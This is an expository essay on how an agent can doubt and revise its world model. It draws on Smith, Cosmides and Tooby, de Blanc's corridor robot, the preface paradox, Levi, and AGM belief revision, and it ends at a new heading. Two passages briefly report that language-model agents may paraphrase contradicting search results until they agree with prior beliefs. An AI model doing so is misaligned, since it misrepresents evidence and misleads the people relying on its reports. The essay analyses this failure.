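# How an agent can treat its own model of the world as possibly false and build a new one

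## What does it mean to keep a model of the world apart from the world?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a language model that books train tickets. Many agents choose their actions using a world model, an internal description of what the world contains and how it behaves, from which they predict what they will observe. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, reduces the core of the idea to one operation, predicting the next state of the environment from its current state and an action. By repeating this operation, an agent can compare several courses of action before taking any.

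*What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) argues that any agent that reasons about the natural world will have mistakes in its model of it. The agent reasons internally about things that are mostly outside it, so it has to work with stand-ins for them. Every stand-in leaves something out, since the only fully accurate representation of a bicycle is the bicycle itself. Careful logic doesn't prevent errors either, because valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. Mathematical objects are the exception, because a computer can represent them exactly.

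An agent that works for long outside mathematics needs a way to treat its world model as possibly false, find out when the model does not fit, and replace it with a better one. Logicians, statisticians, philosophers of science and AI researchers have all worked on parts of this problem. Every part requires the agent to tell its model apart from the world, an ability that a program does not have automatically.

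### The actual world, the stored beliefs and the represented world

With a printed street map, we can distinguish the town itself, the sheet of paper with lines and names on it, and the town as the map depicts it, which may still have a bridge that the council pulled down ten years ago.

An agent's situation has the same parts. The actual world is whatever produces the agent's observations, whether or not the agent describes it correctly. The stored beliefs are physical records inside the agent, such as sentences in a database or numbers in a table. The represented world is the world as it would be if those records were true. The stored beliefs and the represented world are different, though people easily confuse them. If an agent stores the same beliefs in two formats, it has two sets of records but one represented world. If the records contradict each other, they describe no possible world,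 but the agent still has them and can repair them.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, drew nearly this picture, with a "model", his word for the represented world, between a program and the real world. He was criticizing program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Such a proof shows that a program meets a specification, but programmers write the specification in terms of the model, so the proof doesn't show whether the model resembles the real world. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relationship between the model and the real world.

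Smith's main example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The program had worked correctly by the standards of its model, but the designers had not thought of the moon, so the model did not include one that could return a radar signal. Proving the program correct would not have added it. The people who assessed the threat caught the error with knowledge from outside the model: the system was new, international tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith's milder example is a traffic light that changes when a metal detector under the road registers a car. A bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector, so when only a bicycle is waiting, the junction is empty in the controller's model.

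Smith concluded that an agent cannot use a simulation to test whether its model fits the world, because the simulation runs on that same model. Further reasoning within the model may reveal a contradiction, but the agent needs observations of the actual world to learn that its model contains the wrong things.

### Planning on a model that carries no label

A program can plan directly on its stored beliefs. It holds a table of what each action does in each state, uses the table to find a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and carries out that sequence. Nothing in the program marks the table as a description of the world rather than the world itself.

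The psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, called this design naive realism and suspected that it is the ancestral condition of all animal minds. In such a design, they wrote, "true equals accessible", meaning that the mind's mechanisms use whatever data they find. They rejected the description of such a mind as believing everything in it to be true, because the mind does not distinguish between true and false.

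A program of this kind can still change. When new data make an old entry obsolete, it overwrites the entry, much as a computer overwrites a memory register. But it cannot keep an entry and also register that the entry is false or doubtful, because that would require a second record about the first. Cosmides and Tooby give a simple example: the words "The statement is false that", with the sentence "anthropology is a science" stored underneath them. The added words govern what the agent may do with the sentence. The agent can keep the sentence and reason about it while keeping it separate from its beliefs. Without the added words, the sentence could combine with everything else the agent has stored.

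Smith's paper describes an accident of this sort. An operator in the American defense system mistakenly mounted a training tape, which held a simulation of a full-scale Soviet attack, on a computer that then happened to take over from the primary machine. For some tense moments, the simulated attack passed for a real one. The data were fine as a record of an exercise, but they had lost the label that identified them as one.

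An agent can demote a belief *p* to "it appears that *p*", as Cosmides and Tooby put it, and still use *p* to choose actions while it examines where *p* came from and what would follow if *p* were false. But labels take up storage and processing, and Cosmides and Tooby presume that people always remain naive realists about whatever they leave unlabeled in their reasoning at a given moment. An agent has to reason from something, so the useful ability is to examine a particular piece of its model when there is cause, rather than to doubt everything at once.

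An example from *Skill: The Map Is Not the Territory* (Yudkowsky, 2012) shows why it is useful to separate a belief from the world. A driver has not reached the hotel and begins to wonder about a wrong turn. The driver may or may not be lost, and may or may not believe it, which makes four cases. Someone who is on the right road but believes otherwise wastes five minutes asking for directions. Someone who is lost but believes all is well keeps driving, and in Yudkowsky's example drives the rental car into the sea. A driver who cannot separate the belief from the road can imagine being on course or being lost, but not being lost while feeling on course, which is the most harmful case and the only one that gives a reason to stop and check.

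Current AI agents do not automatically keep their model of the world apart from the world. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that run on language models, distinguishes a persistent world model from a working copy. The agent reads the working copy at the start of each step, reasons over it, and writes it back at the end. If an observation contradicts the working copy, the agent should revise the copy. Language-model agents can instead paraphrase the contradicting result, such as the output of a search tool, until it agrees with what came before.

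### Four kinds of change

An agent that can question its beliefs still has to decide what kind of change to make when something surprises it. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work. One morning she sees that the 8:10 has already left. This is a new fact within her model, which already allowed for both possibilities. Over some weeks she finds that the ride takes 27 minutes on average, where she had assumed 20. She changes only the value of that parameter in her model.

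She has also been sure that the bus stops at the hospital, and has planned to visit a friend there on the way home. The bus has never stopped there. She has to withdraw a belief, along with the plan that depended on it. This is revision: the belief was mistaken about a world that has stayed the same. (Had the company closed the hospital stop last week, the world would have changed under a belief that used to be right. The word for that case is update.)

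Then she learns there is no timetable. The company sends a minibus whenever enough passengers have booked by phone, and it had been leaving at 8:10 because of her neighbors' habits. No departure time in her timetable would be correct. She needs a model based on bookings instead of a fixed departure time, and adopting one is model replacement.

Model replacement changes the ontology, meaning the kinds of objects, states and variables that a model uses. Davis and colleagues illustrate the term with electric circuits. Engineers often think of a circuit as components joined by connections that carry signals instantly. When the electrodynamics matter, they need a model in which signals take time to travel and a resistor is an extended medium with a wave passing through it, and they can't get that model by correcting a resistance value in the first one.

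*Theory Formation by Abduction* (O'Rorke, Morris and Schulenburg, 1990) credits the AI researchers McDermott and Doyle with distinguishing, in 1980, between routine belief revision and the reorganization of a world model. The paper's example of reorganization is the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning substance gives off a component called phlogiston, which fits the fact that charcoal loses weight as it burns. In 1772 Lavoisier recorded that sulfur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. He went on to develop a theory without phlogiston, in which a burning substance combines with a gas from the air. Chu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for present-day systems, between prediction failures caused by wrong parameters and those caused by too narrow a class of models.

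An agent whose model conflicts with an observation can't tell from the conflict alone whether to revise a belief or a concept. *Signature Entrenchment and Conceptual Changes in Automated Theory Repair* (Li, Bundy and Philalithis, 2022) describes ABC, a program that repairs small logical theories when they conflict with observations. One theory contains the rule that nobody has two mothers, and records that Lily and Anna are each Victor's mother. It follows that Lily and Anna are the same person. A repair program can block that conclusion by deleting one of the records, which is ordinary belief revision. It can also keep both records and change the concept of a mother, by giving the relation an extra slot for "birth" or "step" and restricting the rule to birth mothers. Since both repairs address the same contradiction, ABC has to rank the possible repairs by other means.

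The kind of change a discovery requires also depends on what the agent had considered beforehand. Its hypothesis space is the set of possible worlds or models to which it gives some probability. In Bayesian updating, the standard account of learning from evidence, the agent shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted its observations well, but it never adds a hypothesis to the set. If the woman had given even a small probability to buses on demand, she could have arrived at that model by Bayesian updating, with no replacement needed.

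An agent can't put every possibility into its model from the start. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an agent is part of the world it models. An exact model of the world would therefore have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and leave no room for anything else. An agent smaller than its world has to leave some possibilities out, so realizability, the assumption that the true world is among those it kept, can fail.

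### A corridor with one cell too many

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor detects only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor actually has five cells. De Blanc starts after the robot has discovered this and has a five-cell model, and asks what happens to its goals. How a robot could discover the error and arrive at the new model is a separate problem.

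In de Blanc's version, moves never fail and the robot knows this, so it discovers its model's error too easily. If it starts at the left end, its model of a four-cell corridor predicts the reading "right end" after three moves to the right. The robot would instead read "neither", which would refute the model. Real robots rarely get such clear evidence. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes dead reckoning, in which a robot tracks its position from its own actions alone. Wheels slip or are not quite the right diameter, and the errors accumulate until the estimate is useless. A sensible designer would let the robot allow for such errors.

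Suppose that in the robot's model any move can fail, leaving the robot in the same cell, with a probability *s* that the robot does not know. In the actual corridor, no move ever fails.

| | In the represented world | In the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | four | five |
| Probability that a move fails | *s*, unknown | zero |
| Moves from left end to right end if none fails | three | four |
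| Readings on such a trip | neither, neither, right end | neither, neither, neither, right end |

On every trip from left to right, the robot now makes four moves and gets the same readings: neither, neither, neither, right end. A four-cell corridor could also produce these readings if one move failed in the middle, so no single trip contradicts what the robot believes.

De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from uncertainty about which model is correct. The robot has plenty of the first kind. It does not know *s*, and when it reads "neither" it may give some probability to the second cell and some to the third. But its hypothesis space consists of four-cell corridors, one for each value of *s* between zero and one, so it gives no probability to a corridor with a fifth cell.

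To get out of this position, the robot must do three things. It must store its belief that the corridor has four cells so that it can later withdraw the belief and any conclusions drawn from it. It must notice when a series of readings fits its model poorly, even though the model allows each one. And it must build a model with a fifth cell, which its current model does not represent, and find reasons to adopt the new model.

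## Can an agent believe its model and also believe that it may be false?

An agent that acts on its model while doubting it has two attitudes that are hard to reconcile. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) illustrates the difficulty with an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one also contains mistakes. Each attitude is reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, because the book can't contain mistakes if every statement in it is true.

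The author in Makinson's example says in the preface that the book contains mistakes, which is a stronger claim than saying that it could contain them. In 1956 A. M. MacIver had discussed the weaker case, in which a person believes that a train leaves at 10:15 but adds "I could be wrong". A careful account of the word "could" might remove MacIver's puzzle, but it would not remove Makinson's.

Suppose a robot has 100 independent beliefs, each with a probability of 0.99. Independent means that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. The robot should bet heavily on each belief by itself, but it should also bet that at least one is false, because the odds of that are about 1.7 to 1.

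If the robot accepts any statement with a probability of at least 0.99, it does not yet accept that it has made a mistake, since that has a probability of only 0.63. With 459 such beliefs, it does. Its own rule for accepting beliefs then gives it an inconsistent set. (Independence matters here. If the beliefs stand or fall together, all of them are true with a probability of 0.99. If they are about 100 lottery tickets, exactly one of which wins, each belief that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.99, and they can't all be true.)

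An inconsistent set of beliefs is a practical problem for a program that reasons by logic. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that draws conclusions from all its beliefs at once could derive that it should drive through a wall.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that the author must change some of these beliefs to have a rational set, but the argument doesn't determine which ones.

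In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) later accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He called the rule that lets a reasoner join any two conclusions with "and" unreliable, and partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. With the numbers above, the probability that all the joined beliefs are true is 0.98 for two of the robot's beliefs and 0.90 for ten. An agent that never joins all its beliefs never derives the contradiction, but any long plan depends on many beliefs at once, so the agent has to keep track of how much probability it loses by joining them.

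Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that the preface writer has inconsistent beliefs. He appeals to sensitivism, the theory that a person's beliefs can vary with the situation. An agent could similarly treat the length of the corridor as settled while it plans a route and as open while it checks its map.

### Certain now, open to correction later

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent should be certain of everything it fully believes. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) traces this view to Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism. Peirce thought that the mere logical possibility of error does not make a belief doubtful, and that rephrasing a belief as a question produces only "paper" doubt. He thought real doubt needs a positive reason, usually a surprising experience. For Levi, whatever conflicts with an agent's full beliefs is not a serious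 possibility for that agent. If the robot fully believes that the corridor has four cells, it rules out a fifth.

*Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry* (Gava, 2014) reports that Levi found it incoherent to hold that something is true and also stress that it could be false. By this standard, Makinson's author should not write the preface. But Levi separated whether a belief could be false from whether the agent might one day change it. The robot can consistently say that the corridor has four cells and that it may later have reason to give up this belief. Levi called beliefs that are open to change in this way corrigible.

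Makinson's author had inferred present mistakes from past ones. Levi objected that anyone who calls a past belief a mistake relies on present beliefs. He asked what entitles a person to trust the present belief that past inquiry contained errors while doubting their other present beliefs. But to learn how often it goes wrong, an agent only needs its log of corrections to be right, and the evidence for that log can be much stronger than the evidence for its average belief.

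Levi worked for years on another problem with his position. An agent that is certain of a belief and wants to arrive at the complete truth seems to have no reason ever to drop the belief. It would think it was giving up something true, which it might never get back. It could then only add beliefs, and none of its beliefs would be corrigible. Levi replied that an agent needs to avoid error only in its next step. Giving up a belief without adopting its negation, which logicians call contraction, can't introduce a falsehood. The agent can look further ahead when it seeks information, so it may drop a belief now to make room for a more informative theory later. Gava doubts that Levi needed this reply, because once evidence has given the agent a reason to doubt a belief, the agent is no longer certain of it and can drop it even while seeking the complete truth.

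The evidence enters through what Levi called routine expansion. Before any data arrive, the agent adopts a program for turning inputs into beliefs. A sensor reading can therefore give the agent a new belief that contradicts an old one. Gava explains that the agent can then give up the new belief or the old one, or suspend judgment about both. It should choose the option that loses the least informational value, and suspend judgment if there is a tie.

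Olsson had objected that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can't deliberate about this choice, because it no longer has any standard of what is possible. Peter Gärdenfors, another theorist of belief change, called this state of inconsistency "epistemic hell". In response to Olsson, Levi changed his theory and held that the agent must retreat from an inconsistency by routine, without deliberating. Programmers do something similar with an exception handler, which is code that runs when the main program can't continue.

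Certainty can still stop an agent from looking for evidence. Olsson uses an example from one of Levi's own books: before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush and his advisers presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, so they saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue. Levi's routine would have helped if a report had flatly contradicted their belief, but an agent may never receive such a report. The robot in the corridor never does, since it can always explain a surprising observation by assuming that a move failed. It would need some other reason to question its belief that the corridor has four cells, such as the possibility that a different model would explain more.

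Some philosophers suspect that Levi's dispute with his opponents is mostly about words. Gava notes that many fallibilists, who hold that any belief may be mistaken, could claim to mean just what Levi means. Misak's *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry* argues that Levi and Peirce agree on the fundamental issues, including certainty and the revision of belief. Leite's *Fallibilism* describes the central insight of fallibilism as the idea that a person can treat an issue as settled for current inquiry and action while staying open to new evidence, which would suit Levi rather well. There is still a difference for a designer, because Levi's robot needs a procedure for withdrawing beliefs but stores no doubt about a belief while it holds it.

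### Keeping every probability below one

The preface paradox does not arise for an agent that reasons in probabilities. The agent can consistently give each of 100 statements a probability of 0.99 and give all of them together a probability of 0.37. It does not also have to decide whether it "believes" them. It only has to avoid giving a probability of 1 to any statement that the world could make false. Doing so would give every alternative a probability of 0, and because Bayesian updating multiplies the starting probability, an alternative that starts at 0 stays there whatever the agent observes.

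*Skill* recommends the habit of thinking in probabilities. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 75 percent also gives its negation 25 percent, and so has hopefully considered more than one possible world. Using a number also reminds them that they are dealing with a belief, since the statement itself is either true or false.

A reader's comment under the essay casts some doubt on this. Participants in a forecasting contest estimated the chance that the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 1, 2013. The count stood at 242,000 and was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, so at that rate it would pass the threshold in about a week. Some participants still answered 75 percent. The commenter suspected that they were turning "pretty sure" into a fairly high number without picturing what would have to happen for the count to stay below 250,000.

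A program can fail to consider another world in a more damaging way, by being certain of something that all its hypotheses share. The robot in the corridor is uncertain about where it is and how often its moves fail, but all its hypotheses give the corridor four cells. It therefore assigns a probability of exactly 1 to "the corridor has four cells", even though no programmer entered that number.

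The probabilist can reply that the robot should reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the models it has formulated is true. The robot can then doubt all of those models at once, though it is hard to say what the catch-all hypothesis predicts. To have this doubt, the robot must also represent its models as models.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Cosmides and Tooby's label, which marks a stored sentence as false or doubtful, is a simple case of metarepresentation, the representation of a representation. It suggests another way out of the paradox. Suppose the robot's model, M, consists of 100 statements. The robot stores each one in the form "according to M, the corridor has four cells", and adds that at least one statement in M is false. These 101 beliefs are consistent. In the same way, a historian can report everything in a medieval chronicle and add that the chronicle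 contains mistakes.

The trouble is that the robot also has to move. "According to M, the door is on the left" gives it no reason to turn left unless it relies on M. If relying on M means believing all 100 statements, the contradiction is back. But an agent can reason within M as people reason within a supposition, and then follow the resulting plan because M is the best guide it has. That last belief is about M, and it can be true even if M contains mistakes. (The robot's beliefs about M may be false as well. If it tries to say so about all its beliefs at once, including that very one, it runs into self-reference, which is a separate difficulty.)

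Developmental psychologists use the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to study when children come to understand beliefs as representations. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of where the object is and, separately, where the character thinks it is. *Davidson on Believers* (Roskies, 2015) reports that most developmental psychologists think children lack this ability until about age four. Others think the classic tests demand too much language or self-control, and that infants show the ability before they can speak.

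The philosopher Donald Davidson made a much stronger claim, that nobody can have beliefs at all without the concept of a belief. In "Rational Animals", he uses surprise to argue for this. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you might simply stop believing in the coin. To be surprised, you also have to notice the contrast with what you believed before and conclude that your earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with beliefs must be open to such surprises. He also thought that only creatures with language can have the concept of a belief, though he conceded that he could not prove this.

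Roskies answers that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes all of Davidson's premises true. If it means the understanding that the false-belief test measures, two-year-olds are a problem for Davidson. They can say that they think the ball is under the bed but, on the usual view, would fail the test, so they would have beliefs without the concept. If infants understand false beliefs before they speak, the concept does not require language.

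"Concept of belief" could also mean something weaker, an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson's use of surprise suggests that he meant this. But Roskies argues that infants already show surprise without language. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy follow it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy.

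Someone defending Davidson could say that the infants were merely startled. Looking longer shows that something in the infant registered a mismatch with what it expected, but not that the infant formed the further belief that its earlier belief was false. This distinction is the useful part of Davidson's argument for designing an agent, whatever one thinks about infants or language. Many programs compute a prediction error, the difference between a predicted and an observed value, and can use it to adjust their parameters without recording that a particular belief was false.

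### Smith's stronger demand

Smith wrote in 1985 that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the real world. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a system needs more than beliefs about its beliefs, a view he summarized in the Scientific American article *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. People divide the world into objects, properties and relations in ways that depend partly on their interests and culture. Smith calls this registering the world. A system that manipulates representations without understanding what they are about is doing what he calls "reckoning". For "judgment", a system must tell appearance from reality, defer to reality when the two conflict, and test its own way of registering the world against reality.

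Smith's example is a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air by itself. He would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that what he had just drunk wasn't coffee. Since impossible things do not happen, he would treat what he seemed to see as evidence of a mistake and try to correct it. The mistake might even lie in his scheme of registration, which he would then have to replace.

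So deferring to reality can mean rejecting what the senses report. This is sensible for a single odd observation, but an agent that does it habitually can stay wrong. When the robot explains an unexpected "neither" by a failed move, it reasons as Smith does when he suspects that he blinked. It goes wrong because it gives the same explanation on every trip.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes a passage from the book in which Smith describes a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick and has no way of understanding that anything has changed. It can't distinguish a particular stick from the description "what is in the drive", which now fits a different one. To do so, it would have to keep track of something it can't detect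 at that moment.

Several of Smith's conditions concern what a system does, so an experimenter could test for them. The tests below are possible ones, not Smith's own.

| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Tell appearance from reality | Give the agent a faulty reading and see whether it can record the reading without accepting it |
| Tell an object from a description that fits it | Swap the object, reveal the swap later, and see whether the agent corrects its earlier conclusions |
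| Defer to reality | Supply repeated, independent readings against the model and see whether the agent changes the model |
| Hold the scheme of description to account | Put the agent where no setting of its current variables fits, and see whether it looks for new ones |
| Have something at stake, and care about it | A designer can make the system vulnerable to damage, but there is no agreed test of whether the damage matters to it |
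| Be committed to the world | No agreed test |

Keer has trouble telling where Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and where he is pointing to a theory that doesn't exist yet. David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed in a comment on her essay that the book's key observation is that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean. He thought this was right and important. Without that understanding, an experimenter wouldn't know what to look for. An agent could pass every test in the first four rows while people still disagreed about the last two.

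Smith predicted in 2019 that the neural-network systems of the time would not develop into general intelligence, even with faster processors, more data and better algorithms. In Scientific American he wrote that no reckoning system understands what it is talking about, and that having a world model is not enough, because no finite model captures everything relevant. That limit applies to any agent, including a human. Experiments can test whether a particular system can notice that its model has left something out, but results from 2019 can't answer that question for systems built since.

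### Does an agent ever compare its model with the world?

Smith assumes that there is a reality to defer to. Some critics think the distinction between map and territory is misleading, because an agent can never compare its map with the territory directly. It can only compare a prediction with a record of a sensor reading, and both are representations inside the agent. When the robot describes "the actual corridor", it produces another description. Only someone outside the corridor could fill in a column headed "in the actual world". An agent that forgets this may mistake its favorite description for reality, and the distinction will then have made it more dogmatic.

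The critics are right that the comparison is between representations, but these come from different sources. The robot's model produces the prediction, and the corridor helps produce the reading. However firmly the robot predicts "right end", it can still read "neither". Such failures come from outside the model, and they are the reason to suppose that something besides the model exists. *Skill* notes that being wrong feels just like being right unless one can check by experiment. If two people disagree about where a marble is, each person's belief will feel true to them, but they can compare both beliefs with the same marble.

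To use this, the robot needs to treat "the actual world" as a name for whatever produces its readings and leave open what that is like, but it doesn't need a true description of the corridor. It also has to keep its expectations from changing the readings. If a language-model agent paraphrases a search result so that it no longer contradicts the agent's model, the agent is comparing its model only with itself.

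### The least an agent has to represent

All this suggests that an agent needs fairly little to doubt its model: a name for the model, a predicate for the model's accuracy, and a link from that predicate to observation.

The name, such as M, lets the agent refer to the model as a whole. The agent can then have beliefs about M, keep M after it stops relying on it, and compare M with a rival model.

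The predicate lets the agent record that M is inaccurate, or probably inaccurate, without deleting anything from it. A single verdict of true or false on the whole model would be of little use, because the probability of at least one error is 0.63 in the example with 100 beliefs, and an error is nearly certain in a larger model. The agent should therefore apply the predicate to individual parts of M and relative to particular purposes. For example, M may be accurate about where the walls are but not about the number of cells, or good enough for finding the left end but not for counting moves.

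The link can be a record of the probability M gave each reading before it arrived, and a rule for lowering the agent's estimate of M's accuracy when M keeps predicting badly. Without such a link, an agent can label every belief "this may be false" and never change any of them, which Peirce called paper doubt.

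## How should beliefs be stored so that one can be withdrawn?

If the robot in the corridor doubts its belief that there are four cells, deleting that belief from memory may not be enough to withdraw it. If the robot also stores that the floor plan shows four cells and that the floor plan is accurate, it will derive the deleted belief again the next time it reasons. Deletion also leaves in place any conclusions the robot has already drawn from the belief, such as that it can cross the corridor in three moves. To withdraw a belief properly, an agent has to find both the beliefs that support it and the conclusions that depend on it.

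Philosophers and logicians have asked how a rational agent should withdraw a belief, while programmers have built systems that do it. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, found it amazing that almost no publication from either group cited the other's work, even though both were working on the same problem.

### The AGM theory

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change now called AGM, after their initials. Most later work builds on it. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislature repealing a rule has much the same problem as the robot, because the rule may follow from others still in force.

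The theory describes an agent by its belief set, *K*, which contains everything that follows logically from what the agent believes. If the robot believes that the corridor has four cells, its belief set also contains "the corridor has four cells or it is raining in Lima". Any other claim could replace the one about rain, so the set is infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Levi took the belief set to be what an agent is committed to believing, which is far more than it actually believes.

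AGM has three operations on a belief set:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

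To accept that the corridor does not have four cells, the robot first withdraws the belief that it does, and then adds the new belief. The order matters. If the robot added the new belief first, its belief set would contain a contradiction and therefore every sentence in the language. It could no longer tell what it used to believe. (If builders had lengthened the corridor overnight, the robot would need update instead, which has a logic of its own.)

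AGM doesn't prescribe one way to contract a belief set. It gives conditions, called postulates, that any rational contraction should meet. Three of them matter here:

- Success: *K* ÷ *p* does not contain *p*, unless *p* is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: *K* ÷ *p* contains nothing that was not already in *K*.
- Recovery: if the agent adds *p* back, it regains everything it had before. In symbols, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*.

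Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses, but keeping all of one of the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p* would keep too much. Let *p* be "the corridor has four cells" and *q* be "it is raining in Lima". Since the robot believes *p*, its belief set contains both "*p* or *q*" and "*p* or not-*q*". Together these imply *p*, so one of them has to go, but a largest subset always keeps the other. If the robot then learns that *p* is false, the remaining sentence implies either that it is raining in Lima or that it is not. The same holds for every other statement, so after correcting one belief the robot would believe either that statement or its negation.

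In AGM the agent therefore selects some of these largest subsets, ideally the ones most worth keeping, and retains only what they have in common. Selecting all of them discards too much. An agent that did so and then learned something contrary to its beliefs would believe only that one thing and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the AGM postulates for revision permit even this. The postulates rule out some bad ways to change a belief set, but the designer still has to decide which beliefs are worth keeping.

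### Holding the same beliefs in different ways

A belief set doesn't show which beliefs the agent holds independently and which it derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Let *p* be "the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry" and *q* be "Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". Abe's belief base is {*p*, *q*}. Bob's is {*p*, *p* ↔ *q*}, where *p* ↔ *q* means that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it.

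Bob can derive *q*, and Abe can derive *p* ↔ *q*, so they have the same belief set. Then both learn that the party won't support the subsidy. Abe replaces *p* with ¬*p* and still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy. Bob does the same, but he concludes from ¬*p* and *p* ↔ *q* that she won't.

AGM can reproduce this result by giving Abe and Bob different rules for selecting what to keep, but somebody has to supply those rules. With belief bases, the difference between Abe and Bob is already in what each has stored. A base can also be finite, and one that contains a contradiction is still a particular list of sentences, which an agent can inspect and repair.

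Kernel contraction, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced in the 1990s, works directly on a belief base. A kernel for *p* is a minimal set of stored sentences that implies *p*: if any sentence is taken out, the rest no longer implies it. Suppose the robot stores five sentences:

- *a*: The floor plan shows four cells.
- *b*: If the floor plan shows four cells, the corridor has four cells.
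- *d*: The corridor has four doors.
- *e*: If the corridor has four doors, it has four cells.
- *g*: The charger is at the right end.

The robot wants to withdraw "the corridor has four cells", which is not on the list but follows from it. It proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every kernel for the unwanted belief. Here they are {*a*, *b*} and {*d*, *e*}.
2. It cuts at least one sentence from each kernel. It can look at the plan again and count the doors again, so it keeps *a* and *d*, and cuts *b* and *e*.
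3. It keeps everything else, which leaves {*a*, *d*, *g*}. From these it can no longer derive that the corridor has four cells.

If the robot had removed only *b*, the belief would still have followed from what the robot believes about the doors. The sentence about the charger is in neither kernel, so the robot has no reason to remove it.

The result depends on how the designer divided the beliefs into sentences. If the base had contained "the floor plan shows four cells and the charger is at the right end" as a single sentence, a robot that removed it would also have lost the charger's location. Logically equivalent bases can therefore give different results when a belief is withdrawn, which some logicians dislike. For a designer, this is mostly a reason to store beliefs in small pieces.

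### Why a restored belief should not restore everything

Recovery has been the most disputed of the AGM postulates. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Soon afterwards, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, which only the novel supports.

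The problem comes from the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which the reader never thought about. It was in their belief set while they believed she had a son, because a conditional follows from its second half. The sentence does not imply that Cleopatra had a child, and recovery requires the reader to keep it. Once the reader accepts that she had a child, it follows that she had a son.

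A belief base avoids this. The reader stores only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Each sentence alone implies that she had a child, so each is a kernel, and the reader must remove both to withdraw that belief. When the reader later adds "she had a child", the base does not imply that she had a son.

In another example, recovery restores a belief that the new information doesn't support. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. When they stop believing he is a criminal, they must also stop believing he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so by recovery the person must again believe that George is a mass murderer.

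Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that no weaker replacement for recovery has gained wide acceptance as a postulate for belief sets. One alternative, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either she loses the belief about Shakespeare when she gives up the one about the car, or she loses the belief about the car when she gives up the one about Shakespeare. Hansson's more modest condition for belief bases allows an agent to drop a stored sentence only if that sentence helps to imply what the agent wants to withdraw.

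### Storing the reasons

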